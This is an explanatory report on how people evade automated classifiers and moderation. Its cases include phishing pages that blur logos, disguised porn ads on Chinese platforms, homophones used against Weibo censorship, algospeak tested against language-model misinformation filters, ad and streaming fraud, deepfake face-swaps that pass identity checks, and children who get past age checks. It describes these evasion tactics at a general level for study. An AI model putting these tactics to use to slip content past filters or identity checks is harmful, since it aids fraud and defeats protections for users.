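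They then turned to a security company whose detector combines several image classifiers, which recognise logos, compare pages visually and find login forms. The detector sends pages to human analysts when its score is uncertain. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages, and among those aimed at the 40 most targeted websites it marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through screenshots of 4,600 of these pages before they had 100 that could be adversarial examples, and then stopped. The pages they discarded had confused the detector for other reasons, such as a new logo missing from its training data.

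| What the researchers saw | Pages, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The numbers add up to 147 because some of the 100 pages used several tactics. Many of these tactics stop software from reading the company's name, an approach phishers have used for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the attackers probably relied on low-effort guesswork rather than gradients. They stress that they can't prove this, since a lucky guess and a calculated change can look the same, and the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. They published the screenshots so others can judge. Some of the pages may not be evasion,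 because careless copying can also blur a logo.

The bigger problem is that analysts never see a page that the detector confidently passes as safe. In an invented example, phishers post 950 crude pages and 50 calculated ones. The detector blocks 70% of the crude pages, passes 10% and is uncertain about 20%. It passes 90% of the calculated pages and is uncertain about the rest. The analysts would see 190 crude pages and five calculated ones, so less than 3% of the pages they reviewed would be calculated. Of the 140 pages that got through, 45 would be calculated, or almost a third. A search through uncertain cases therefore can't rule out a small number of much better attacks.

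### Why cheap tricks may be enough

Attackers also have economic reasons to use crude methods. A phisher could learn how this detector classified a page only by subscribing to the company's product, loading the page and waiting to see whether it was blocklisted. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in a 2022 exchange that the main expense is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no common feature for defenders to block, rather than calculating an adversarial example. Earlier in that exchange, Battista Biggio, a well-known researcher in the field, had suggested that automated searches may still help to find blind spots in complex systems.

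Changes that take little effort can also work reasonably well. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) tested 18 phishing detectors against 12 kinds of attack. The most realistic attacks reduced the detectors' performance by 3–10%, though some detectors were unaffected. That is far less than the near-total failures in many laboratory papers, but it could still be worth the small effort for a phisher. Phishers have less reason to work on a perfect disguise, because a page that gets past the detector still has to fool its visitors.

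A contest in 2021 showed how misleading it can be to measure an attack's cost in queries. Entrants had 42 days to alter the code of ten phishing pages so that seven detectors gave them low scores, without changing how the pages looked. They could see the scores, and the organisers ranked them by successful evasions and then by queries. Four teams got every page past every detector:

| Final place | Queries | Day of last submission |
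|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | 42 |
| Second | 343 | 41 |
| Third | 608 | 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | 42 |

The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used about half as many queries as the person in third place, who worked alone but finished a month earlier. The winners may not have worked every day, however. They could also see on a public leaderboard how few queries they needed to win, and said they had dropped a plan to copy the detectors, which would have taken many more queries. A phisher has no leaderboard and might well prefer the third-place approach, or the fourth-place one, which was probably automated and needed less human effort.

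Simple methods also did well in a similar malware contest in 2020. The winning defence stopped 77% of the malware that attackers submitted, but the winning attackers used known techniques to get all 50 of their samples past every detector.

Researchers have paid little attention to these costs. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, 72% focused on attacks, and 27% never mentioned economics. Many of the papers that measured costs left out people's time and expertise. Only 5% tested attacks on malware, phishing or network-intrusion detectors, which face attackers daily. The review covers research published at leading security conferences, not what attackers do, but it helps explain why the laboratory results differ so much from the phishing pages.

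### Altered advertisements on Chinese platforms

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, built a program to find what other detectors had missed, so they didn't have to depend on one detector's uncertain cases. They searched two Chinese platforms that ban pornography, the forum site Baidu Tieba and the microblogging site Sina Weibo, for pornographic pictures that advertise apps, websites and other products. Spammers alter these pictures to get them past filters, but they still have to show a contact, such as an account name or QR code, and leave enough of the image clear to attract customers.

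The program used both constraints. It first looked for text or a QR code, then located each person in the picture and checked that region separately, so disguises elsewhere had less effect. Finally, it ran four widely used detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept the picture only if at least one of them missed it.

| | Baidu Tieba | Sina Weibo |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures collected in 2018 | 3,813,888 | 228,810 |
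| Altered advertisements found | 3,395 | 958 |
| Share of pictures | 0.09% | 0.42% |
| Accounts that posted them | 3,080 | 472 |
| Accounts gone by 30 August 2018 | 2,748 | 73 |

Baidu had removed 89% of the accounts, and Weibo 15%. But Baidu had more time, because the researchers stopped collecting from Tieba in mid-July and from Weibo on 25 August. Spammers had taken over at least 211 of the Weibo accounts from ordinary users, so banning those accounts would also punish the victims.

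Each of the four detectors caught only 28–40% of the altered advertisements, and 36% of the pictures got past all four. The detectors' true catch rates were probably higher, because the researchers left out pictures that all four had caught. The spammers added visual noise to almost half of the pictures, covered parts of about a third and rotated a quarter. They combined at least three techniques in 816 pictures.

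Yuan and colleagues also looked for barely visible changes of the kind that laboratory attacks produce, and found none. To test their program, they used a standard gradient attack to make 200 images with such changes, all of which fooled Yahoo's detector. The program caught 196 of them. This makes their negative result more convincing than the one from the phishing study, although the test didn't cover attacks designed to fool both Yahoo's detector and their program.

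The program's accuracy on real traffic is harder to judge. In a test on 250 altered advertisements and 250 other pictures, all labelled, it found 212 of the advertisements and wrongly flagged 21 of the other pictures. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 340,000 of the four million pictures, but it flagged only 4,353 in all. The test was evidently a poor guide to real traffic, in which about one picture in 930 was an altered advertisement.

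The results may not apply to other countries, because a smaller search of Twitter found six such pictures among 80,000. Yuan and colleagues think the difference is due to China's stricter censorship, which gives spammers more reason to disguise their pictures.

The spammers also reused their material. One picture appeared on Tieba 4,171 times, posted by 251 accounts. In the largest campaign, 1,238 of the 1,325 pictures were variants of a single image. Once an operator has found one copy of a picture, it can search for the others without classifying each one from scratch.

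### The Christchurch video and digital fingerprints

Platforms do this with digital fingerprints. An ordinary computer checksum changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it can find only exact copies. A perceptual hash is a fingerprint that stays similar when a picture stays similar. The version that Yuan and colleagues used, to compare the frames of animated pictures, turns each image into a string of 128 bits. The distance between two images is

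*d* = (number of bits that differ) / 128.

Identical images have a distance of 0, and unrelated images have a distance of about 0.5 because half of their bits agree by chance. An operator stores the fingerprints of banned images and blocks uploads whose fingerprints are close enough to one of them. Looser matching catches more altered copies but also wrongly flags more images.

The best-known test of such a system followed the attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 15 March 2019. The gunman killed 51 people and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Facebook said that fewer than 200 people watched the live broadcast and that the first user report came 12 minutes after it ended. Its classifiers had not flagged the video, which the company attributed to having too few similar videos for training. Fingerprint matching could not detect it either, because nobody had yet stored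 a fingerprint of the video.

In the next 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies, blocking more than 1.2 million of them, or about 80%, during upload. Up to 300,000 others appeared on the site before Facebook removed them. These figures exclude copies Facebook never found, so the true share it blocked must have been lower.

Facebook counted more than 800 visually distinct variants of the video. It said that some people had worked together to edit the video to defeat its systems, while others had changed it without trying to evade detection, such as websites that cut it for their own reports. Both kinds of change make the video harder to match. Facebook fingerprinted the variants as it found them and also began to match the sound.

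Facebook shared the fingerprints with other companies through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry group that later became independent. In May 2019 New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, in which governments and technology companies promised to act against violent extremist content online. Facebook also began to suspend people from live broadcasting after one serious violation, and announced $7.5 million for research on detecting manipulated media. The suspensions can prevent a live broadcast, which fingerprints can't, but only if the person has already broken a rule.

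### Homophones on Weibo

Text has no equally convenient fingerprint, because a writer can replace a word entirely. Chinese has many homophones, words that sound alike but are written with different characters, and internet users have long used them to get around censorship. For instance, the Chinese word for "river crab" sounds almost the same as the word for "harmonise", which is slang for censoring. But once a substitute becomes popular, censors can add it to their list of banned words.

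In *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015) tested a program that replaced each sensitive word with a homophone made of common characters, chosen at random each time. The censor would have no single substitute to ban, and blocking all of them would remove many innocent posts.

Researchers took 608 posts that Weibo had previously censored and reposted them from new accounts, both unchanged and with some words replaced by homophones. They checked every minute for up to 48 hours whether the posts were still up. The unchanged posts lasted an average of 1.3 hours before Weibo removed them, and the altered ones lasted 3.9 hours. Weibo eventually removed about the same share of each.

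The delay helps someone announcing a protest that afternoon, but does little for someone who wants a post to stay up. It also suggests that Weibo didn't rely only on its keyword filter, since the altered posts were eventually caught. Earlier research had found that large numbers of human censors also review posts.

The researchers also asked native speakers to read the altered posts, and most of these readers understood 99% of them. Ordinary users would probably understand fewer, because the researchers had told these readers that some words had been replaced with homophones.

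The researchers estimated that blocking every homophone could wrongly remove about 20 million posts a day, a fifth of all posts on Weibo. Having people check the possible matches would take 15 hours a day for each banned word. For the 422 banned words in the study, that comes to 6,330 hours a day, or about 790 people working eight-hour shifts, if none of the work overlaps. The estimate assumes that the censor relies on matching words. Using a classifier that considers the rest of the sentence, or restricting the accounts involved, could take much less work.

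### How far algospeak can go

People who use algospeak usually can't rely on a program to generate new substitutes. They want a large audience to understand "unalive" for "kill" or "seggs" for "sex", so they need words that many people already know. Anyone who maintains a filter can learn those words too.

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, measured the tradeoff between hiding a message and keeping it understandable. They wrote 20 false claims about COVID-19 and altered them with seven kinds of substitution at five strengths, producing 700 messages. They then tested whether seven language models could identify each message as misinformation and, separately, recover the original words.

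The table shows how many replaced words it took before one of the models, GPT-4o-mini, failed half the time at each task.

| Kind of substitute | Words replaced before the model misses half the false claims | Words replaced before it fails to recover half the meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Spellings that form another word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Abbreviations | 4.3 | 4.1 |
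| Paraphrases | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Spellings that form no known word | more than 5 | more than 5 |

For most of these substitutes, the model could no longer interpret the message before it stopped flagging it. An evader who changed enough words to beat this model would also have confused a reader with the same knowledge. Simple misspellings stayed readable but hardly helped the evader, since the model still flagged more than 80% of the messages at the highest strength.

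People may do better than the model because they share more context with the writer. Someone who has often seen "unalive" already knows what it means. Fillies and colleagues expect the balance to shift as a community gets used to its substitutes, but they tested only language models. Some of the missed messages may also no longer have been misinformation. If emoji replace most of the important words in a claim about masks, a model that finds no false claim isn't necessarily wrong.

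### Penalised words and suspected ones

The Weibo experiment compared the same posts with and without the sensitive words, so it gives good evidence that those words affected how quickly posts disappeared. The evidence about TikTok, the platform most closely associated with algospeak, is much weaker. TikTok publishes no statistics showing which words it penalises, according to the University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024).

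Most of what is known about users' reasons comes from interviews, such as those in Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*. The nineteen creators, interviewed in summer 2022, had mostly learned by trial and error or by watching others. Many made videos about sex education, race or LGBTQ+ life that they believed broke no rule. TikTok removed one creator's video about sexual assault for harassment after the creator wrote the word "harassment" in it. A version with a censored spelling stayed up. Another creator spoke openly about abortion rights and was surprised that others thought they had to disguise the subject.

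The interviewers sought out people who used algospeak, and only 19 of the 198 they contacted took part, so the interviews can explain how such people think but not how common their experiences are. The removal of a video also doesn't show whether a word caused it, or which one. The sex educator Evie Plumb lost her TikTok account, according to *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, but losing a whole account is even weaker evidence about a particular word. Even on Facebook, a blocked user typically can't tell which of several layers of defence blocked them.

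A false belief can easily survive in these conditions. If 100,000 creators each post a video with a harmless word and 2% of all videos do badly for unrelated reasons, 2,000 creators will see a video fail after using the word. If they switch to a substitute, 98% of their next videos will do fine, which seems to confirm that the word was the problem. Creators who always use the substitute never find out whether they need it.

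*Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) gives "lesbian" and "dead" as examples of words that users worry about. The Illinois research found self-censorship among people of all backgrounds, but those most afraid of suppression were mainly from marginalised groups. They may be right to worry more, since Perspective and similar classifiers have given high toxicity scores to harmless sentences about identity. But fear alone doesn't show that TikTok penalises a particular word.

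Substitutes also spread for reasons unrelated to the platform where they appear. In *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao studied algospeak in more than 200,000 Chinese film-summary videos from 96 YouTube channels, most of which were also prominent on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. A creator who uses the same captions on both sites would bring substitutes meant for Douyin to YouTube, whether or not YouTube objects to the original words.

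A researcher could test whether a platform really penalizes a suspected word by posting matched pairs of videos, with and without the word, from comparable accounts and comparing how many people saw them. The test would need many pairs because a video's reach varies so much for other reasons. No one appears to have published such a test for the words that TikTok users commonly avoid.

### What platforms say and do about substitutes

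Platforms mostly deny that there is anything to evade. A YouTube spokesperson told the BBC that the platform "does not have a list of banned or restricted words", and Meta and TikTok gave similar answers, according to a BBC article reprinted in The Star as *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025). Even if no such list exists, a word can still raise a classifier's score for a post. YouTube says it considers context, but the examples from TikTok suggest that automated systems sometimes get context wrong.

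TikTok has also blocked searches for some substitutes. In June 2022, searches for 67 of 70 known algospeak terms returned videos. The other three, two terms for suicide and one for cannabis, led to a reminder of the rules or a crisis helpline. TikTok may have recognised other substitutes without blocking searches for them.

Platforms often keep the details secret, arguing that people would use them to cheat. EFF, a digital-rights group, replies that a good security system should work even if opponents understand it, and that creators can lose income to mistakes they can't explain. It points to Tracking Exposed, a group of European engineers and designers who test platforms' algorithms from outside to replace users' theories with data. Publishing every rule would also help spammers, but a platform could tell a creator why it removed or restricted a particular video without publishing every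 rule.

Dash (2026), in *We are going to kill "unalive"*, reports hearing people say "unalived" in conversation, where there is no algorithm to evade. He argues that users should go back to plain words, partly because substitute words defeat the filters that people choose for themselves. Someone who has set an app to hide posts about rape will still see them if the people posting write "grape".

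## Court and company records of faked behaviour

Prosecutors can often establish why someone tried to evade a classifier, because they can obtain the evader's emails and bank records. Someone who merely finds a blurred logo on a phishing page can only guess why it is blurred. In most of the cases described here, the evaders made money by faking ordinary activity, such as viewing ads, listening to songs or typing at work.

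### Methbot and 3ve

Advertisers commonly pay a small sum each time a web page shows their ad to a visitor. A fraudster can therefore create a website, send programs to "visit" it and collect the money, as long as the advertising companies mistake the programs for people. AdNauseam's users also generate false ad activity, but they aren't paid for it.

In November 2018, US prosecutors in Brooklyn charged eight men with running two such schemes. The 13 counts included wire fraud, computer intrusion, aggravated identity theft and money laundering, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*.

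The first scheme, Methbot, ran from September 2014 to December 2016 and used 1,900 servers to load ads on more than 5,000 fabricated websites, according to CyberScoop. The US Department of Justice (2018) alleged in the indictment that the defendants rented the servers from commercial data centres in Dallas and elsewhere. Few people browse the web from a data centre, so the defendants made the servers look like home computers. They registered more than 650,000 internet addresses as if they belonged to household customers. Their programs faked mouse movements, scrolled down pages, stopped videos partway through and appeared to be logged in to Facebook.

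In the second scheme, 3ve (pronounced "Eve"), the defendants loaded ads in hidden browsers on 1.7 million infected computers belonging to other people, costing businesses $29 million (Bisson, 2018). The false visits came from real home internet addresses, so an advertising company that blocked one might also lose a real customer.

3ve sent 3 to 12 billion requests to sell ads each day, according to a count by White Ops, a company that sells bot detection. If all of them came from the infected computers, each computer sent roughly 1,800 to 7,100 a day. Even the lower figure averages more than one a minute, but a single web page can send many requests, so the traffic from one computer may not have looked very strange.

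White Ops exposed Methbot in December 2016 by publishing its internet addresses, which advertising companies could then block all at once. The same approach would have worked poorly against 3ve, because its addresses belonged to households that knew nothing about it. White Ops instead worked with Google and other companies to trace the network, and the authorities shut it down after the first arrests.

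The two schemes together cost companies about $36 million, according to MSSP Alert. When prosecutors announced the charges, police had arrested three of the eight defendants, in Malaysia, Estonia and Bulgaria, and five were still free. A jury convicted Aleksandr Zhukov, the man arrested in Bulgaria, for Methbot in May 2021 after a three-week trial, the US Department of Justice announced. A judge later sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3,827,493, roughly half of the more than $7 million that the department said he and his partners had stolen.

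### Michael Smith's streams

In September 2024, prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with faking listeners by using bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), quotes many of his emails, which show what he was trying to hide and why.

Streaming platforms typically set aside part of their revenue and divide it by number of plays. If the pool is *R* dollars, real listeners play *S* songs and bots play *F*, the bots' owner receives

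*R* × *F*/(*S* + *F*).

If a $10 million royalty pool is divided among 990 million real plays and 10 million false ones, the owner of the falsely played tracks gets $100,000 and everyone else loses 1% of their royalties. Smith's scheme did reduce artists' royalties, but each artist lost too little to notice. His lawyers later argued that it had not really affected any artists.

In October 2017 Smith emailed himself an estimate of his income. He had 1,040 bot accounts, each of which could play about 636 songs a day. At half a cent per play, that came to $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. Each account would earn $3.18 a day, so it could cover an ordinary subscription of about $10 a month in just over three days. A platform that took a month to find and close such an account would barely have reduced his profit, but refusing to pay royalties on the false plays would have reduced it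 much more.

Smith needed more songs because he expected platforms to notice if any one song became suspiciously popular. In May 2019 he wrote that a song with too many streams "comes down". From 2018 an AI music company supplied him with songs, eventually thousands a week, in return for a share of the proceeds. He gave them random titles such as "Zygophyceae" and credited them to invented artists such as "Calorie Event". The table shows why more songs helped, using the 661,440 daily plays in his 2017 estimate.

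| Number of songs | Average plays per song per day |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6,614 |
| 10,000 | 66 |
| 200,000 | 3.3 |

Prosecutors exaggerated how much Smith could lower each song's play count by spreading plays across many songs. They wrote that a billion plays spread over tens of thousands of songs would give each song only "a couple" of plays, but with 50,000 songs the average would be 20,000. Those plays could build up over years, though, so any one song's daily count could still be low.

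Spreading the plays did not hide how the accounts behaved. To play 636 songs a day, an account has to start a new one every two minutes and 16 seconds, day and night. To make each account look like a separate customer, Smith used false names and different payment cards, and concealed that all the accounts were running from his home. By 2023 his volume had grown to about four times the daily rate in his 2017 estimate, according to WSOC-TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026), which reports 80.9 million streams in one month of that year.

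### Five years of warnings

Music companies suspected Smith early on:

| Date | Who raised the suspicion | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | A distributor, which delivers music to platforms | It warned him that one song fitted the usual pattern of abuse |
| October 2018 | Several music stores, through the same distributor | The distributor planned to remove all his releases |
| March 2019 | A streaming platform | It took down his music and withheld money |
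| March–April 2023 | The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), which pays US songwriters | It stopped his royalties and confronted him |

Smith denied everything each time, and once accused the platform of slandering him. He also learned from the warnings. In December 2018, two months after the distributor threatened to remove his releases, he told his partners they needed many more songs to get around the platforms' new anti-fraud policies. The spammer in Lowd and Meek's model similarly learns from verdicts by trial and error, although Smith's tests were slower and cost him money.

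The indictment doesn't explain what first made the MLC suspicious. The MLC's staff evidently asked about Smith's output, because his representatives tried to explain how he could write and record so quickly, and insisted that he was the "human" author. The size of his catalogue kept any one song from standing out, but it also made it hard to believe that he had written them all.

Spotify says it stopped most of the fraud on its service. It told Music Business Worldwide that Smith had earned only about $60,000 from it, or 0.6% of the $10 million that prosecutors alleged, although Spotify usually accounts for around half of all streams. One news outlet identified Spotify as the platform that acted in March 2019, based on the wording of its rules. If that is correct, its defences clearly saved it a lot of money. But the comparison with its usual share assumes that Smith would otherwise have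 divided his plays among platforms as ordinary listeners do. Once Spotify cut him off, he had good reason to use his bots elsewhere, so some of the money Spotify saved may have come out of other platforms' royalty pools.

### Smith's sentence and what followed

Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries up to five years in prison, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. He agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Bitdefender. That is less than the $10 million in the indictment and the $12 million Smith had boasted of in an email.

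Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October 2026 (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years, and stressed how long the fraud had lasted and how often he had lied about it (Cooke, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, 2026). Music companies had told the court that people commit streaming fraud partly because they see little legal risk.

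The next day the US Copyright Office opened an inquiry into streaming fraud. Houghton (2026), in *US Copyright Office Probes Music Streaming Fraud*, reports that the office asked how common the various schemes are and how well platforms detect them. First comments were due on 23 November and replies are due on 21 December 2026.

False plays can be hard to separate from real ones, even after an arrest. In 2024 a Danish court sentenced a man to 18 months for inflating the plays of 689 songs. Prosecutors alleged that he earned 4.38 million kroner from false plays but could prove only 2 million (about $290,000).

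### Video that passed a face check

A fraudster has to imitate a particular person to pass a video identity check. Two people in China began doing this in 2018 to get into a local government's tax system. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI failures, they set up a shell company, used the system to send invoices to supposed clients, and collected $77 million. If that figure is the face value of the invoices, they probably kept much less, because people who sell false tax invoices usually charge a small percentage of the face value.

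MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the US non-profit MITRE, also lists the case. According to a copy of its record in Prompt Risk DB, the attackers gave the service a generated video of the victim, and the service accepted them as the victim. Neither record includes how the authorities discovered the fraud.

AVID files the case under adversarial examples, which is misleading because the software may well have correctly identified the face in the video. It failed to detect that the victim was not in front of a camera.

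Liveness checks are meant to prevent this mistake. In the simplest, the user has to blink or turn their head, which a printed photograph can't do. But a face-swapping program can put the victim's face on a live person who does both. If someone feeds a false video directly into the software, there is no mask or screen to detect. Operators therefore also look for signs of manipulation in the picture and test whether the video comes from the device's camera. These tests have their own false positives. A strict check might reject honest customers who use software that changes their camera picture for work calls.

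In December 2025, ATLAS added a test by staff at iProov, a company that sells face verification. They used face-swapping to get past liveness checks and complete an identity check under a false identity, according to Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*. ("KYC" is short for "know your customer", the checks a bank makes on new clients.) The test shows that such an attack can work against at least one system, but not how often criminals succeed, and iProov benefits if banks worry about the problem. Attempts are common, as ID.me found in its checks for US state agencies.

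### Simulated typing at Wells Fargo

In May 2024 the US bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees in its wealth and investment management business after reviewing allegations that they simulated keyboard activity to appear to be working. Bloomberg reported the dismissals in June, citing the bank's disclosures to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers. The bank did not explain how the employees had simulated the activity or how it found out.

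Software that records typing measures work only roughly. It can register an employee as idle during an hour-long phone call advising a client, and it counts automated typing as activity. Employees may fake activity because they are avoiding work, or because they expect the software to misjudge work they are doing. The disclosures don't show which reason applied to the people Wells Fargo dismissed.

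An employer could check suspicious typing against the emails and documents it should have produced. That would be more reliable than looking for unusual typing patterns, but the employer would also have to read more of what honest employees write.

These employees were in a much weaker position than Smith, who could replace a closed account within days. An employee has only one account, in their own name, and can be dismissed the first time they are caught. The dismissals became public only because US securities firms must report why a registered employee left. A company that dismissed a software engineer for the same reason would not normally have to tell anyone.

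### What gave the schemes away

Methbot's programs could imitate any number of visitors, but they all had to run on machines that the defendants controlled, and White Ops could trace those machines. Smith hid his machines better and spread plays over thousands of songs and accounts, but he couldn't hide that the royalties came back to him. The MLC also had an advantage over any one platform, because it receives royalties and play counts from many of them and can add up what one songwriter earns.

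Smith also depended on other people. The indictment mentions four co-conspirators and workers he paid to open accounts, any of whom could have reported him. It doesn't mention an informant or explain how investigators got his emails.

The role of classifiers in the detection is harder to determine. Spotify credits both automated and manual reviews for limiting Smith's earnings, and software probably produced some of the early warnings from other stores. White Ops uses software to distinguish bots from people, but its staff also had to trace the networks. The public record doesn't show what role software played in the Chinese and Wells Fargo cases.

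In Smith's case, at least, the main failure came after detection. Companies flagged him repeatedly from 2018, but he kept collecting royalties for years by denying the fraud and continuing to use other platforms and distributors. By contrast, in the laboratory experiments on bank fraud where one flag froze the account, a flagged thief got nothing more from that customer. An agreement to share warnings would have helped more against Smith than a more accurate classifier. Spotify, Amazon Music and several distributors have since formed Music Fights Fraud, an alliance against streaming fraud.

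These records cover only people who were caught. They also over-represent large schemes, because prosecutors have little reason to spend years on someone who made $5,000 from false plays and stopped. This helps explain why volume and money trails feature so heavily in them. A small fraud with little of either would be less likely to reach a court, however well or badly it imitated human behaviour.

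Industry estimates suggest that the court cases cover a tiny part of all such fraud. BuzzFeed News cited an estimate that advertising fraud would cost $19 billion in 2018, more than 500 times the combined losses from Methbot and 3ve over about four years. Beatdapp, a company that sells fraud detection to the music industry, estimates that streaming fraud takes $2 billion a year from artists. At that rate, Smith's $10 million over seven years would be less than a thousandth of the total for the period. Both estimates may be too high, since companies that sell protection benefit from large numbers, but even if the true figures were a tenth of these, nearly all of the money would have gone to people who do not appear in these cases.

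## Surveys and official tests of age checks by face scan

Teenagers who get past an age check rarely end up in court, so most of the evidence about them comes from surveys and tests of the checks.

New laws have made these checks common. Britain's rules to protect children online took effect on 25 July 2025. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten social platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. A platform can ask users for an identity document or ask them to look into a camera while software estimates their age.

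### How software estimates an age

Developers train a neural network on photographs labelled with each person's age. The network then estimates an age for a new picture, and the operator compares the estimate with a threshold. Some programs give only a yes or no answer to whether the person meets the threshold. Unlike face recognition, age estimation doesn't need an earlier picture of the person, and the operator doesn't have to keep the new picture.

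In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (2024), Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues tested age-estimation software for NIST on about 11 million photographs from US government files. Their August 2025 update includes 97,599 visa photographs of 15-year-olds, taken in Mexico. The average error on these photographs ranged from 1.85 years for the best of 33 algorithms to 11.34 years for the worst, with a median of 3.65. The best algorithm placed only 42% of the 15-year-olds within a year of their true age.

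These averages ignore whether a guess was too high or too low, so Hanaoka and colleagues warn against using them to judge pass-or-fail checks. If one program guesses 17 for every 15-year-old and another guesses 13, both have an average error of two years. But with a minimum age of 16, the first program accepts every 15-year-old and the second accepts none.

Errors also varied with sex, region of birth and picture quality. Webcam pictures from border crossings generally gave worse results than photographs from immigration offices, and pictures taken on a teenager's phone in a dark bedroom could well give even worse ones. Hanaoka and colleagues did not test disguises or make-up.

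### A 15-year-old and a limit of 16

A two-year error can easily change the result for someone close to the age limit, though not for a 40-year-old. If the best algorithm's average error of 1.85 years applies at every age, and its errors are normally distributed with overestimates as common as underestimates, the standard deviation is 1.85 × √(π/2), or about 2.32 years.

A child who has just turned 15 passes a limit of 16 if the estimate is at least one year too high. The chance of this is

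1 − Φ(1/2.32) ≈ 33%,

where Φ(*z*) is the share of the normal curve below *z* standard deviations. A child who has just turned 12 needs an error of four years, which has a chance of about 4%. The software also makes the opposite mistake, refusing a third of people who have just turned 17.

Children are more likely to pass if they can retry the check. If the errors were independent, a 15-year-old with three attempts would have a 70% chance of passing at least once. The real figure is probably lower, because software tends to repeat its mistakes about the same face.

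### British children and the drawn moustache

Internet Matters' *The Online Safety Act* (2026) reports a survey of 1,270 UK children aged 9 to 16 and their parents, conducted in September and October 2025. In the survey, 53% of the children said a site or app had asked them to verify their age in the previous two months, and 32% said they had got past an age check in that time. The percentages for individual methods add up to more than 32%, so some children must have used several.

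| Method | Children who used it | What it avoids or fools |
|---|---|---|
| False birthday | 13% | A question about age |
| Another person's login | 9% | A check on the child's own account |
| Another person's device | 8% | A check on the child's own device |
| VPN, which hides the user's location | 7% | Rules that apply only in Britain |
| Another person's ID | 6% | A document check |
| Random photo | 3% | Facial age estimation |

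Only the last method is clearly aimed at the face classifier. Of the children who had faced an age check, 37% had used facial age estimation, which is only about 20% of the whole sample. If everyone who used a random photo was in this group, about 15% of the children who had a face scan got past it that way. This is a rough estimate from rounded figures, but it should concern an operator more than the 3% figure.

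The survey results do not include drawn-on moustaches, the method that made headlines. Fortune (2026) put "false moustaches" in a heading next to fake birthdays and borrowed logins, and Euronews (2026) wrote that a third of children had bypassed checks, some by drawing moustaches on their faces. The moustache accounts came from focus groups in February 2026 with 23 children and 21 parents. One mother said she had caught her 12-year-old son drawing a moustache with an eyebrow pencil, and that the software had verified him as 15.

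*Response to Internet Matters report*, by the Age Verification Providers Association, the trade body for companies that sell age checks, says Internet Matters confirmed that drawn facial hair came up only in the focus groups. The charity had added to the confusion, because its own web page lists drawing on facial hair among the methods used by the 32%.

The mother's story also doesn't show that the moustache made any difference. Another 12-year-old boy said that Roblox, a gaming platform, had estimated his age as 15, and he didn't mention a disguise. In any case, an estimate of 15 would be too low to pass an age limit of 16.

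Better face software would not stop several of the other methods. Among the parents, 17% had helped their child past a check and another 9% had knowingly allowed it. One girl said her mother had used her own ID so that the girl could broadcast live on TikTok. But a check that is easy to evade can still keep some children out. About a third of the children who met a check didn't complete it, some because they thought it was too much effort and others because they realised the content was meant for older people.

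The survey relies on children's own accounts of what they did. Parents answered first and then handed the survey to their child, who, with a parent nearby, may have kept quiet about evading checks. Other children may have exaggerated. Internet Matters also warns that some children may have been remembering events from before the new rules took effect.

### Australia's first three months

For *Early days, early insights* (2026), the eSafety Commissioner, who enforces Australia's age rules, surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and one parent of each in November and December 2025. The Commissioner surveyed 1,021 of these families again in March and April 2026. The published results compare the two sets of answers from the 803 children who were still under 16.

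| | Before the rules | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |

The share of children with accounts fell by about a fifth, but the share using the platforms fell by only about a twentieth. The rules restrict accounts, and anyone can watch YouTube, for instance, without one. About 13% of the children had lost or given up all their accounts, but most of them still used the platforms. The survey had no comparison group unaffected by the rules, so it can't show how much of the change the rules caused.

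Two smaller surveys also found widespread use. The University of Newcastle's *Australia's social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the under-16s in a study of 408 adolescents still used restricted platforms after three months. In a survey by the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, 61% of 12- to 15-year-olds who had held accounts before the ban still had at least one, according to TechSpot. The Commissioner's figures imply about 71% for children aged 10 to 15.

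The Commissioner's survey also asked 357 children why they still had accounts. They could give several reasons, and different ones for different platforms.

| Reason | Children who gave it |
|---|---|
| The platform had not asked them to verify their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or above | 37.1% |
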